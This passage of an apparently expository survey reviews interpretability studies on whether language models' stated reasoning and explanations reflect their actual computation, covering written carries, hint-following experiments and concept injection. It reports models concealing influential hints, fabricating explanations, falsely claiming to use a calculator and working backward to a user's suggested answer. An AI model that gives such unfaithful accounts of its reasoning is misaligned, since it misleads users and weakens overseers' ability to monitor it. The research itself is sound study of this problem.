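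Haiku's circuit responds to whether a name is familiar and does not compare an answer with anything. Familiarity usually goes along with knowing the answer, but it did not in Karpathy's case. The word "check" suggests a different process, in which the model retrieves an answer, examines it and then decides whether to give it. The test described earlier for such a stage was to insert a wrong date and see whether the model caught it.

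Even so, the circuit can reasonably be called a stage. It has a distinct function, its result affects whether the model answers, and the researchers could disturb it separately, though only with strong interventions. It doesn't need to finish before the search for an answer begins, and it can stop an answer without being one of the steps that produce it. The description "I checked whether I recognised the name" would be roughly right, but "I recalled the answer and then checked it" would be wrong about both the order and what was checked.

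Haiku's apology briefly describes its own processing, since "I cannot find a definitive record" implies that it searched for one. The graph shows only that the unfamiliar name did not switch off the default refusal. The phrase probably comes from human writing. A person could also explain the two answers from general knowledge, because Jordan is famous and Batkin is not.

The apology's statement that Haiku had no reliable information about Batson is different, because it was a report on the model's own knowledge, and Haiku had not yet written an answer from which it could have inferred this. Activating the "known answer" features removed the disclaimer and made the model invent an answer. The report therefore depended at least partly on an internal state, as grounding requires. Lindsey and colleagues are unsure whether that state reflects any deeper awareness of what the model knows, or only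 a guess based on the name. If it is a guess, Haiku's statements about its own knowledge can be wrong even when they are grounded. The explanation it would probably give for "Austin", by contrast, would be right whether or not it was grounded.

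## Carrying the one in writing: when stated steps do the work

Claude 3.5 Haiku had already answered 95 when it claimed to have carried a 1, so the claim could not have affected the answer. Suppose a model instead writes "6 plus 9 is 15, write 5 and carry 1" before it answers. Every later forward pass can then access the written 1 through attention. If the model uses what it has written, carrying is a real stage of its computation, even if it never carries within a single forward pass.

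### How writing adds steps

A forward pass can perform only a limited number of steps that depend on one another, however long the prompt is. When a model writes a token and reads it back, the result of one pass becomes the input to another. *Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) proves that, for some problems, a model whose chain of thought is replaced with filler can't be more accurate than the best fixed-depth circuit for the task. This holds for any transformer, however it was trained.

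The researchers tested the theorem on a task equivalent to tracking an object through up to 128 rotations, with 60 possible final orientations. Small transformers that wrote down the orientation after each rotation always got the answer right. When the researchers replaced these steps with filler or random tokens, accuracy fell to between 1.5% and 1.9%, about the same as guessing. Models that answered directly could follow about 8 rotations with two layers, 30 with four and 110 with eight.

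A circuit of fixed depth can add numbers of any length because it can work out all the carries in parallel, so addition is not a task of this kind. The theorem therefore doesn't show that a model has to write its carries down, and only experiments can show whether it uses the carries it writes.

Zhu, Wang and Sui (2025) ran such an experiment for *Chain-of-Thought Tokens are Computer Program Variables*, using a small Qwen model they had trained to write out long multiplication. When they changed a written carry from 2 to 4 while the model was calculating 8493×7, it wrote 59471 instead of 59451, as the altered carry required. But when they changed a carry from 0 to 9 in 7967×1000, the model altered the next digit and still wrote the correct product. Zhu and colleagues think it had learned to copy a number when multiplying by 1, which would explain why the changed carry didn't affect its answer.

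### Sums with and without written steps

In the single-author preprint *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, Dalton (2026) studied written carrying in a more ordinary model, Olmo-3-7B-Instruct. Its developers released versions from three successive points in its later training. The SFT checkpoint was trained to imitate example answers (supervised fine-tuning). The DPO checkpoint was then trained on pairs of better and worse answers (direct preference optimization). The final model was also trained on problems whose answers a program can check, with a reward for correct answers.

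Each version attempted 128 sums at each of three lengths: 2, 4 and 6 digits. One prompt asked for only the answer, and another asked the model to solve the sum step by step.

| Version | Sums compared | Answer only | With written steps | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 383 | 79.1% | 84.1% | +5.0 |
| DPO | 312 | 83.3% | 80.8% | −2.6 |
| Final | 291 | 86.9% | 93.1% | +6.2 |

Only the final model's gain was statistically significant, but the SFT checkpoint gained almost as much, so this doesn't establish that later training made written steps more useful. On the 290 sums that both versions completed under both prompts, the gains were 2.4 and 6.2 points. The 3.8-point difference has a confidence interval from −2.1 to 9.7, so the true difference could easily be zero.

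The comparison also leaves out every sum that a version failed to finish within 2,048 tokens under either prompt. This excluded one sum for the SFT checkpoint but 93 for the final model, 65 of them with six digits. The 93.1% therefore covers only the sums that the final model finished under both prompts, and a user would probably count the others as failures.

### Swapping the carry inside the network

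Dalton also looked for carries in the activations of the SFT checkpoint and the final model. At the end of the prompt, probes correctly identified whether a column received a carry 71% of the time in the SFT checkpoint and 74% in the final model. Always guessing the more common answer would score 57%. Two-thirds of the way through the written working, the probes scored 57% and 61%. These figures are averages over all 32 layers, but even the best layer reached 67% at that point. The carries were therefore readable before the model began writing, though far less clearly than in Yan's study of Llama, and barely readable during the calculation.

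Dalton then tried to change the carry, using sums in which it should affect only one digit of the answer. If a column contains 3 and 4, for example, an incoming carry changes its digit from 7 to 8 and the column produces no carry of its own. Moving the activations along the direction a probe had found had no more effect than moving them in random directions.

Distributed alignment search did little better. On 64 new pairs of four-digit sums with opposite carries, swapping the part of the activations it had identified produced the predicted answer in one pair (1.6%) for the SFT checkpoint and eight (12.5%) for the final model. The swapped part took up about half of the activation's dimensions, so the search had not isolated a small part of the activation. Directly patching the activations of eight tokens at layer 27 did not produce the complete predicted answer in any of 64 pairs.

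These failures don't show that Olmo lacks an internal carry or doesn't use one. Dalton notes that the carry might be spread over many tokens and layers, or stored in a form that linear methods miss. The experiment may also have intervened in the wrong place, or the model may add without using this variable at all. It could also have taken the carry from the written working. The working supplied for the alignment search stated each carry in words, and the swap left those words unchanged, so the model could still have used the original value at later tokens.

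*When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026), a study of a related problem, treats its own failed intervention more strictly. The researchers steered a model's activations towards a different answer. As a check, they did this at the position where the model gives its answer, and none of 400 answers changed. They call the result uninterpretable, because an intervention that fails even there can't reveal much about other positions. Dalton's swaps raise a similar difficulty, because unless one is shown to work in Olmo, it is hard to tell whether the method is ineffective or the carry is absent.

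### Hiding the written carry

The written carries were easier to test. Dalton held the text fixed, blocked all later tokens from attending to a chosen passage, and measured how much the model's predictions changed. Blocking statements that applied a carry had a larger effect on the DPO checkpoint and the final model than on the SFT checkpoint. Blocking punctuation-only separators or repetitions of the question had little effect on any of the three models.

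In another test, each version continued a four-digit sum that the final model had begun. Blocking only the statement that applied a carry, such as "5 + 1 (carry) = 6", did not do much more damage than blocking a random passage. The line before it often gave the same carry, so Dalton next blocked both the statement that produced the carry and the one that applied it. The table gives the percentage of sums each version then got right, with a random pair of passages blocked as the control.

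| Version | Nothing blocked | Random pair blocked | Carry pair blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 92.9% | 89.3% | 57.1% |
| DPO | 78.6% | 71.4% | 60.7% |
| Final | 92.9% | 78.6% | 53.6% |

This is the study's best evidence that written carries contribute to the answer, but it is weaker evidence that the final model depends on them more than the SFT checkpoint does. When Dalton counted only changes to the digit in the relevant column, blocking the carry pair was clearly worse than blocking the random pair for the final model but not for the SFT checkpoint. In overall accuracy, though, the gap between the two kinds of blocking was larger for the SFT checkpoint.

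The sample was small. Dalton reports 51 sums, but the percentages in the table correspond to whole numbers out of 28. Blocking the carry pair also changed digits in other columns and sometimes stopped the model from finishing, so part of the effect may have come from disrupting the working in general.

### Exchanging written reasoning

Dalton also gave each version the others' working on 77 sums and asked for the answer. All three did better with the final model's working than with either of the others'. In a separate test on 100 sums of two or four digits, the SFT checkpoint scored 89% with its own working and 96% with the final model's. The final model scored 91% with the SFT checkpoint's working and 95% with its own. Accuracy depended mainly on which version had written the working, and there was no reliable sign that the final model was better at using it.

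Without any working, the two versions scored 99% and 98% on the same sums, so they did not need written steps, and writing them could lead to a wrong answer. This happened to the SFT checkpoint on ten sums that both versions could answer correctly when asked directly. When given this faulty working, the SFT checkpoint repeated the wrong answer on all ten sums and the final model on seven.

The text clearly influenced the answer, but Dalton accepts that a model might calculate from it, check against it or copy an answer it contains. His and his colleagues' results on maths benchmarks suggest copying. Shuffling the sentences of a finished chain of thought changed accuracy by at most 4.5 points, presumably because the model could still find the sentence that stated the answer. Shuffling the tokens lowered accuracy as much as deleting the chain. Giving a model finished reasoning is therefore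 a poor test of whether it needs the intermediate steps.

### Measuring how much one step matters

A better test is to change one step and predict the new answer. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026) did this in *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?* with two small Qwen3 models, which followed two to six links between invented words and wrote down each word they reached. When the researchers replaced a written word with another, Qwen3-4B gave the predicted answer in 88.2% of cases. When they instead left the text alone and patched in activations from a run where the model had written the other word, it gave the predicted answer in 76.9% of cases. Patching the original fact in the prompt worked only 83% of the time, so 76.9% is close to the most their method could detect.

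Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane conclude that editing the text overstates how much models use their written steps. But their main patch was at layer 8, so later tokens could still attend to the original word in the layers below. Patching may therefore understate how much models use the steps. On either measure, Qwen3-4B used most of what it wrote. The smaller Qwen3-1.7B used less of what it wrote as the task got harder, and its patching figure fell from 68% for two links to 30% for six.

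A model can't already know the answer to a question about invented words, but it may be able to answer ordinary questions without its written steps. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (Jia and Mu, 2026) reports that this depends on difficulty. Jia and Mu corrupted one step in a correct chain of thought, deleted everything after it and made the model continue. Gemma-2-9B then reached a wrong answer in 3.9% of cases on school maths problems, 22.3% on multiple-choice knowledge questions and 40.9% on a set of hard reasoning tasks. They corrupted numbers in the school maths problems and mostly arguments in the other two sets, but difficulty still mattered when they changed only numbers. With number changes alone, the error rate was 64.5% on the multistep arithmetic problems in the hard set.

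When the model recovers from a corrupted step, Jia and Mu infer that the written chain did not determine the answer. This is reasonable, but the model may have read the step, noticed that it conflicted with the question and corrected it. Jia and Mu used another language model as a judge to try to separate silent recoveries from explicit corrections. The judge counted between 4% and 89% of the recoveries as silent, depending on its instructions. Human annotators agreed closely with one another and found more silent recoveries than the original judge had.

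Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025) propose a score for individual steps in *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*. They slightly change the numbers in a step, ask for the answer immediately and measure the change in the model's confidence in its original answer. They do this once with the earlier steps intact and once with those altered too:

True-Thinking Score = ½ (|change with earlier steps intact| + |change with earlier steps altered|)

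The first term is large if the model needs the step even when it has all the others. The second is large if the step can support the answer even when the others no longer support it. In a later revision covering 2026 models, over 30% of the steps that Kimi-K2.6 wrote on competition maths problems scored 0.005 or less. Another model, Nemotron3-Super-120B, kept most of its accuracy after the researchers deleted the lower-scoring half of its steps.

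Zhao and colleagues call the low-scoring steps decorative, but asking for the answer immediately favours calculations over plans, because a plan usually affects the answer through the steps that follow it. In *Thought Anchors*, whose attention-blocking method Dalton adopted, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) found that calculations appeared to matter most when they forced an immediate answer. They then let the model write the rest of its reasoning 100 times with a given sentence and 100 times without it, and compared the final answers. By this measure, sentences that made a plan or reconsidered an earlier step mattered most. The main analysis covered only 20 chains of thought from one 14-billion-parameter model.

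Repetition can also make a useful step look unnecessary. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) reports that altering a single step rarely had a meaningful effect, and attributes this to redundancy in the rest of the chain. Blocking one statement of a carry in Olmo likewise had little effect, while blocking two had a large effect. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) adds that a strong model working through a logical expression may reach the right answer when restarted from any step. No single step then changes its chance of success, although the model may still need to work through the expression.

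### Where a written step comes from

These experiments test how a written step affects the text that follows it. They don't show how the model produced the step, as Jia and Mu point out about their own experiments. Lindsey and colleagues investigated how Haiku produces such steps by building attribution graphs for three pieces of written reasoning.

In one example, Haiku needed the square root of 0.64. The graph showed that the model computed the square root of 64 to find the answer, so the written step described a calculation it had performed.

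In another case, Haiku needed the cosine of 23423, which it can't work out directly. It falsely claimed to have used a calculator, although it had no access to one. The graph showed no sign of a calculation, and the researchers think Haiku guessed, though they can't rule out that their method missed a calculation.

The remaining example used the same cosine, but the user claimed to have worked out by hand that the final answer was 4. The next step was to multiply the cosine by 5. In the graph, features for the user's 4 and for the 5 led to 0.8, which Haiku wrote as the cosine. It had divided the suggested answer by 5 to get a cosine that would produce that answer.

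The researchers confirmed this by inhibiting the features for 4, for 5 and for dividing by 5. Each inhibition moved Haiku away from 0.8. When they changed the user's suggestion, Haiku's reasoning consistently ended at the new number, but in the square root problem, Haiku still computed the root of 64 as 8 when they varied the suggested answer. The graphs don't show why Haiku relied on the suggestion for the cosine. The researchers also chose these prompts with a clear idea of what they would find, so the examples don't indicate how common each kind of reasoning is.

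The 0.8 that Haiku wrote for the cosine would probably pass a test of whether the model uses its written steps. If an experimenter changed it to 0.6, Haiku would presumably multiply by 5 and answer 3. The step would then count as a real stage on the way to the answer, but it would still mislead a reader about where the 0.8 came from, because Haiku wrote as if 4 followed from the cosine when it had worked backward from 4 to get 0.8.

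## Explaining an answer that a planted hint caused

Lindsey and colleagues needed an attribution graph to discover that Haiku had arrived at 0.8 for a cosine by working backward from the answer a user suggested. Researchers can catch some omissions of this kind without looking inside the network. They add a hint to a question, confirm that it changes the model's answer, and check whether the model's explanation mentions the hint. Because they know one cause of the answer, they can judge the explanation on at least that point.

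### Planting a known cause

Suppose a model answers B to a multiple-choice question. A researcher asks again in a new conversation, adding that a professor thinks the answer is C, and the model answers C. If the model then explains its choice only by giving reasons why C is correct, it has left out the hint that changed its answer. Researchers normally hint at a wrong option, since the model might have chosen the right one without the hint.

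Turpin and colleagues introduced this design in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). They used cues such as an answer attributed to an authority figure or a pattern in the positions of the answers, as Young (2026) recounts in *Lie to Me*. The cues influenced the models, but their chains of thought never mentioned them. In 2025, Chen and colleagues tried six kinds of hint on two models that reason in writing before answering. According to Young, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged 25% of the hints that had influenced its answers, and DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 39%.

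Young then tested 12 open-weight models with his own versions of the six hints. Each model acknowledged between 39.7% and 89.9% of the hints that changed its answers. DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 74.8%, almost twice its earlier figure. To explain the difference, Young suggests that his hints were more explicit, that the model may have changed, and that his definition of acknowledgement was broader.

The measured rate of acknowledgement depends heavily on the scoring method. Young's main judge, Claude Sonnet 4, found an acknowledgement in 69.7% of 10,276 cases. A second procedure, which searched for keywords and sent unclear cases to three other models, found one in 82.6%. Qwen3.5-27B ranked seventh under Sonnet's scoring and first under the keyword procedure. For hints attributed to a professor, the two methods gave rates of 53.9% and 97.3%. The keyword search counted almost any reference to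 the professor, while Sonnet had to judge whether the reasoning depended on the hint. Rates from different studies are therefore hard to compare.

Results also depend on which text the judge reads. In *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), Young examined 10,506 cases in which the same 12 models had followed a misleading hint. In more than half, the final answer did not acknowledge the hint, and in 11.8%, neither the answer nor the reasoning did.

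A model may switch to the hinted answer by chance or for other reasons unrelated to the hint. *CRoS* (2026) reduces this risk by using only questions the model answers correctly without the hint, and by making them open-ended, so a random guess is unlikely to match the hinted answer.

### Hints that take work to follow

Dhoot, Hao and Roe (2026) tested 11 models in *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation*. They measured how often each model followed a hint without acknowledging it, then corrected for chance by subtracting how often it picked the same wrong option with no hint. When a tag beside the question stated the wrong answer outright, the difference ranged from 3 percentage points for gpt-oss-120b and Nemotron3-120b to 38 points for GPT-5.5.

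The excess fell close to zero for most models when they had to work out an arithmetic expression to find the hinted option. Claude Opus 4.8 still followed many of these hints, but it almost always disclosed them. This makes sense if the models could not decode the hint within a single forward pass and had to write out the calculation. However, Dhoot and colleagues can't tell whether a model ignored a difficult hint because it failed to decode it or because it was less willing to follow a hint it had to reason about openly. Models also usually mentioned hints they could have decoded silently, so needing to write out the calculation can't be the only reason they disclosed hints.

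Dhoot and colleagues also compared training checkpoints of an OLMo-3 model. The SFT checkpoint often worked out the correct answer, noted that it conflicted with the hint, and described itself deferring to the hint. The DPO checkpoint followed hints less often, but when it did, it tended to construct a derivation that ended at the hinted answer and present it as its own. This resembles Haiku's answer to the cosine problem. Dhoot and colleagues base their description on reading transcripts and make no claim about other models.

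Mentioning a hint is a weaker disclosure than admitting to using it. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) gave 15 open-weight models information about a user's preferences, such as political views, and checked whether the reasoning stated a decision to tailor the answer to those preferences. Every model stated this decision less often when the information came from a tool than when the same text appeared in the user's message. The gap ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B. All the models also stated it less often when they had to infer the preference from raw material such as emails than when they received a summary.

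### Asking for an explanation afterwards

Most of these studies score reasoning that the model writes before its answer, but a user who asks how the model got its answer receives an account written afterward. Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, tested these later accounts by inserting a reason into the model's written reasoning. When they asked for the five greatest scientists of the 20th century, for example, they inserted the thought that the model should avoid Einstein because pseudo-scientific groups had misused his name. The models normally included the expected item in over 99% of their lists, but they usually left it out after an insertion, and the researchers then asked them why it was missing.

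With plausible reasons like this one, Qwen3-235B disclosed the inserted reason 70.9% of the time, DeepSeek-R1 35.3% and Qwen3-8B 14.2%. With an outrageous reason, hatred of humans, the rates fell to 17.9%, 5.1% and 1.0%. When they didn't disclose the reason, the models invented explanations, such as that Einstein would have overshadowed the others. Qwen3-235B disclosed plausible reasons about four times as often as outrageous ones, so lack of access probably doesn't explain all of its failures to disclose.

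The figures for DeepSeek-R1 are probably too low. Hao and colleagues report asking a follow-up question after every run with an inserted reason, but DeepSeek-R1 had kept the expected item in 26% of the runs with outrageous reasons and 44% of those with plausible ones. It had no omission to explain in those runs.

Eftekharizadeh, whose September 2026 preprint included the scrambled-label comparison described earlier, also asked models to explain their answers. The preprint uses 2,116 multiple-choice questions, each preceded by the sentence "A domain expert reviewing this question concluded that the answer is (X)", where X is always wrong. Each model also answered every question without the sentence. Eftekharizadeh then asked for an explanation with a prompt ending in "Why did you choose (X)? Because", which the model continued.

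| Model | Rise in the hinted answer, in percentage points | Explanations that credited the hint |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 68.3 | 1.75% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 63.8 | 0.43% |
| Qwen3-8B | 65.0 | 6.43% |
| Llama-3.2-1B (added later) | 29.7 | 1.37% |

In the first three models, the hint raised the share of answers that gave the wrong option from about 22% to between 86% and 90%. The explanations almost never mentioned the hint, despite its very strong effect on the answers.

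The prompt asked the model to explain X, the hinted answer, even when it had chosen a different one. Qwen3-8B credited or discussed the hint in 16.7% of those cases, but in only 3.1% of cases where it had followed the hint. Explanations were limited to 48 tokens. Eftekharizadeh screened all 8,464 of them for missed mentions of the hint and found eight, seven of which the length limit had cut off. Longer explanations might have mentioned the hint more often, but probably not often enough to change the overall result.

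### What silence leaves open

An explanation that omits the expert's opinion is an incomplete account of why the model chose X. The text doesn't show whether the computation that produced the explanation used the hint, because the same words could result either way. The model may have constructed an argument from only the question and the answer X, or the hint may have influenced which argument it gave.

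Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, found something like the second possibility in reasoning written before an answer. They separated two routes by which a hint can affect the answer:

direct effect = p(x_h, c) − p(x, c)

indirect effect = p(x, c_h) − p(x, c)

Here x is the question, x_h is the question with the hint, c is the reasoning the model wrote without the hint, c_h is the reasoning it wrote with the hint, and p is the average probability of the hinted answer. The indirect effect therefore measures how much the reasoning written with the hint raises the probability of the hinted answer after the hint is removed. When the hint was a professor's opinion, this effect was reliably different from zero on all three tasks and in all three small models, even though the reasoning didn't mention the professor.

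They conclude that such reasoning may be incomplete rather than unfaithful. The distinction is fair, but it does little to help a reader who wants to know why the model chose C. Haiku could also use its 0.8 as a step, but that step still hid the user's suggestion.

Zaman and Srivastava's other argument is weaker. They generated many chains of thought for each question, and Gemma-3-4B had almost a 90% chance of mentioning the professor at least once in 16 attempts. They take the rise with more attempts as a sign that the chains are incomplete. But a model that mentioned the professor at random in one chain out of eight would reach 88% in 16 attempts, because 1 − (7/8)¹⁶ ≈ 0.88. Their automatic judge also missed about two-thirds of mentions, so some of the reasoning it classed as not mentioning the hint probably did. They repeated two other tests on text without any of the hint's words and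 reached the same conclusions.

An explanation written after the answer can't have affected that answer, so this method doesn't apply to it. Eftekharizadeh therefore looked inside the network.

### Three kinds of evidence and their controls

To test whether the explanation used the hint, Eftekharizadeh kept the answer at X and changed the hint to name another wrong option, X′. This slightly changed the model's probabilities for the first token of the explanation. The experiments tried to reproduce the change by intervening on activations, and scored the result as

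Δ = ⟨p* − p, u⟩ / ⟨p′ − p, u⟩

p is the set of probabilities with the original hint, p′ the set with the changed hint and p* the set after the intervention. u is log p′ − log p, and the angle brackets mean multiplying token by token and adding up. A Δ of 1 means that the intervention moved the probabilities as far in that direction as changing the hint did.

The first kind of evidence is attribution, which looks for a few components that carry most of the hint's effect. In a small preliminary test with a different hint, 24 of Qwen3-1.7B's 476 components recovered 91% of the effect on the answer, 2.85 times as much as random components of the same kinds from the same layers. For the explanation, the top 24 components initially recovered 2.42 times as much as the random set. But some components matter for writing any fluent text, so a high score may not be specific to the hint. Eftekharizadeh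 required a ratio of at least 2 on separate questions, but the ratio on those questions was 1.85. The effect was also too small relative to its variation to pass a second check.

Transport means patching activations from the run that produced the answer into the run that produces the explanation. In Qwen3-1.7B, this gave a Δ of 0.194, apparently a substantial effect. The control was to patch in activations from a run whose hint named X′ instead. If the activations carried information about the hint, the two patches should have had different effects, but the second gave 0.189. Splitting the result makes this clearer:

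shared part = (0.194 + 0.189) / 2 ≈ 0.192

hint-specific part = (0.189 − 0.194) / 2 ≈ −0.003

Nearly all of the effect came from inserting foreign activations, regardless of which hint they carried. Eftekharizadeh traced the effect to a misalignment that had placed activations from the hint's words onto other words, and corrected it with a neutral sentence of the same length. The difference between the two patches was then −0.0017, with a confidence interval from −0.041 to 0.022.

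The remaining kind of evidence is recoverability. A researcher decodes the hinted option from the activations, then disturbs the part of them that encodes it. This method produced the strongest result, in Llama-3.2-3B, and the most instructive failure.

### The direction fitted to scrambled labels

Each question gave two sets of activations, one with a hint naming X and one with a hint naming X′. Eftekharizadeh modelled the difference between them as

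d = β_X′ − β_X + error

where each option letter has its own vector β. Fitting these vectors on four-fifths of the questions gave a prediction for the rest. The predictions were very good, with an R² of 0.95. R² is 1 minus the squared prediction error divided by the squared size of the differences, so 1 would be perfect.

For each new question, the direction v pointed from β_X to β_X′. Eftekharizadeh erased this direction from the activation h at the last token before the answer, replacing h with h − ⟨h, v⟩v. If the explanation used the hint through this direction, the erasure should have made the explanation's first token more like it was with the changed hint. The erasure gave a Δ of 0.0028 (confidence interval 0.0022 to 0.0035), which was only 0.28% of the effect of changing the hint but clearly not zero.

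A random direction typical of the model's activations was a natural comparison for the hint direction. It gave values between −0.0010 and −0.0003 in three runs, so the hint direction clearly had a larger effect. Many researchers would have concluded from this comparison alone that the explanation used the hint.

For the stricter control, Eftekharizadeh repeated the fitting after randomly reassigning the option letters for each training question, so that a change from B to D might be recorded as a change from A to C. The activations and the fitting method stayed the same, but the resulting direction could no longer encode which option the hint had named. Erasing this direction gave values of 0.0018, 0.0022 and 0.0017, or 61 to 76% of the original effect. The edits were about the same size, so a larger disturbance doesn't explain the remaining effect. This direction presumably captured something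 general about how activations change when any hint changes.

Eftekharizadeh had decided in advance that the control must reproduce reliably less than half of the effect, so the result failed this test. The rule is sensible, but the remaining 24 to 39% of the effect may still be real. In two of the three runs, the hint direction's advantage over the scrambled one was statistically distinguishable from zero. Scrambling removed the identity of the hinted option, but it also changed which pairs of options occurred together.

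The two Qwen models failed differently. In Qwen3-1.7B, disturbing the hint direction had no detectable effect. In Qwen3-8B, replacing the direction's value with its value under the changed hint had a detectable effect, but it was only about 0.01% as large as the effect of changing the hint.

### A partial pass, and what the tests establish

Eftekharizadeh later tested Llama-3.2-1B under the same rules, and it passed one of the two tests. Erasing its hint direction had no detectable effect. Replacing the direction's value gave a Δ of 0.00047, and the scrambled direction reproduced only 16 to 23% of that. The result passed in all three runs and against both kinds of control.

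However, the edits along the hint direction were about three times as large as those along the scrambled direction and twelve times as large as those along the random one. If the effect grew in proportion to the size of the edit, a scrambled edit of equal size would have reproduced roughly 40 to 65% of the hint edit's effect. That range includes the limit of one half, so the result might well have failed the test if the edits had been the same size.

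Changing the hint also changed both the option the expert named and the expert's position, from agreeing with the answer the model was explaining to disagreeing with it. For all four models, even a perfectly matched edit could therefore show only that the explanation responded to agreement, not to which option the expert had named.

Eftekharizadeh concludes that the experiments do not establish that the explanations had causal access to the hint, but they do not rule it out either. The interventions on the hint direction changed a single position in an early layer, chosen because the hinted option was easiest to decode there. The explanations could have depended on the hint at a different layer, across several positions together, or in an encoding that no single direction captures.

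The model could also have read the hint's own words, which stayed in the prompt throughout. This seems the most important gap, because attention gives the explanation a route to the hint that bypasses the edited activation. Changing those words shifted the probabilities for the explanation's first token, so the explanation was at least somewhat sensitive to them. The small effects of the edits are better evidence about whether the explanation used the traces the decision left in that activation than about whether it used the hint.

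This single-author preprint covers models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. The main tests used one type of hint, and the Qwen models had their written reasoning switched off. Results could differ for larger models, or for models whose decisions and reports share a mechanism. The study's main strength is that Eftekharizadeh fixed the controls and thresholds before reading the final test results, and reported the pass in the fourth model without changing the rules.

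### The same controls for a claimed stage

A stage such as carrying a 1 is harder to test than a planted hint, because researchers must first show that the stage contributed to the answer. Nobody has shown this for Haiku's carry. If a model does carry, researchers would still have to test whether its explanation, "I carried the 1", was based on that carry or only repeated the method taught in school.

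If disabling a few components makes the word "carried" less likely, the researcher should compare them with components that matter equally for writing other explanations. If patching in activations from 36+59 makes the word more likely, the researcher should also patch in activations from 32+57, a sum with no carry. The carry is relevant only if the two patches have different effects.

The scrambled-label control also applies here. A researcher could fit a direction that separates sums with a carry from sums without one, erase it, and see whether "carried" becomes less likely. They would then randomly reassign the labels "carry" and "no carry", fit a new direction, and erase that one with an edit of the same size. If the second erasure lowers the probability of "carried" almost as much as the first, the first result was not good evidence that the explanation used the carry.

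Removing the carry inside the network while the conversation still gives 95 as the answer creates a conflict, and the explanation might change because of that conflict rather than because the carry is gone. The researcher could check by altering the last digit there instead, which also conflicts with 95 but leaves the carry alone. If the model becomes less likely to say "carried" only when the carry changes, a general reaction to conflict is unlikely to be the cause.

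## Which internal contents a model can report

Eftekharizadeh could not establish that a model's explanation used the trace a hint had left in its activations. Lindsey instead put a concept directly into a model's activations, with nothing in the text to reveal it, and asked whether the model noticed anything. If the model can name the concept, it can report at least some of its internal contents. That is not enough for a pipeline account, which also describes what the model did with those contents and in what order.

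### Injecting a concept

For each of 50 words, Lindsey recorded the model's activations just before it replied to a prompt such as "Tell me about bread", then subtracted the average for other words to get a vector that roughly represents the word's meaning. He told the model that researchers could inject thoughts into its activations, and asked whether it detected an injected thought and, if so, what the thought was about. On injection trials, he added a multiple of the vector to the residual stream at one layer, from just before the question to the end of the reply.

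Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 did best, succeeding on about 20% of trials at the most favourable layer and injection strength. A trial counted as a success only if the model said it detected an injected concept before mentioning the concept, and then named it correctly. When no concept was injected, the released versions of the models never claimed to detect one in 100 trials.

Injections about two-thirds of the way through the network had the highest success rate. After injections in later layers, Opus 4.1 sometimes mentioned the concept without claiming to detect anything, or claimed to detect it only after the word had appeared in its reply. Such replies don't meet Lindsey's definition of introspection, which requires internality and a metacognitive representation (the model must have already recognized the state as its own) as well as accuracy and grounding.

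Lindsey explains the need for prior recognition with an example. Suppose an injection makes a model more likely to say "love". Asked what it is thinking about, the model might begin "I am thinking about", as most replies would, and finish with "love". The report would be correct and caused by the injection, but the model would not have recognised anything before saying the word. A yes-or-no question makes this less likely, because being more likely to say "love" doesn't by itself make a model answer "yes". Lindsey accepts that this is only indirect evidence of a metacognitive representation.

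To check whether an injection makes the model say yes to everything, Lindsey injected the same vectors while asking unrelated questions whose answer was no, and found no increase in yes answers. He also checked whether the model was claiming detections because they gave it an opening to talk about the injected concept, such as bread. When he told it to talk about any concept it liked if it detected nothing, the detection rate hardly changed, at 18% of 50 trials.

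The wording of the question mattered more. When he asked only "Are you experiencing anything unusual?", injections raised the rate of yes answers from 20% to 42%, but just 2 of 50 replies suggested introspective awareness. A user who asks how a model reached its answer doesn't tell it which internal events to look for either, so the 20% figure probably overstates what such a question would bring out.

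### Remembering an intention

Another of Lindsey's experiments comes closer to a model explaining what it has just done. He showed the model a sentence, asked for the word that came to mind, and then wrote the model's reply himself, using an unrelated word such as "bread". When he asked the model whether it had meant to say that, it usually called the word an accident. But if he injected the vector for "bread" at positions before the reply, the model more often claimed it had meant the word. Injecting the vector during the later question had no similar effect.

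The model's statement about its earlier behaviour therefore depended on its activations at that earlier point, as a model's account of its processing stages should. The model had not chosen the word, but the injection left something like the trace that a plan to say it would have left. The model also made up reasons for having thought of the word.

This injection worked best slightly past the middle of the network and had no effect at the layer that worked best in the first experiment. Lindsey concludes that models report on themselves through several mechanisms. The best depth for this injection also roughly fits Csordás and colleagues' finding that later tokens use little of what the second half of the network computes, although they studied other models.

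### Detecting a change without identifying it

Noticing an injection and naming the concept may be separate abilities. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the first experiment with 821 concepts on two large open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. Depending on the layer, Qwen claimed to detect an injection in 4 to 54% of its usable replies, but named the right concept in only 1 to 14%. Llama's ranges were 4 to 32% and 1 to 13%.

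"Apple" was the most common wrong guess for both models, making up 75% of Qwen's wrong guesses and 21% of Llama's. The wrong guesses tended to be common, concrete and pleasant things, whatever concept had been injected. If the models could partly read the injected content, their wrong guesses should have been closer to it, such as "cake" for bread. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that detection is content-agnostic, meaning that the model detects something unusual but not what it is. On their account, the model names the right concept only because the injected vector makes it more likely to mention that concept anyway.

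The wrong guesses don't establish this by themselves, because a mechanism that reads the content on some trials and gets nothing on others would also leave the model guessing "apple" on the rest. Stronger evidence comes from interventions that change one ability more than the other. When Lederman and Mahowald wrote the concept into the model's previous turn, where it would normally have said "Ok", correct naming in Qwen rose by up to 17.7 percentage points and detection by up to 11.4. When they stopped the injection before the reply began, naming fell sharply but detection did not. Models also needed fewer tokens to claim a detection than to produce the right concept, and wrong guesses came earlier in the reply than right ones, which suggests that detection comes first.

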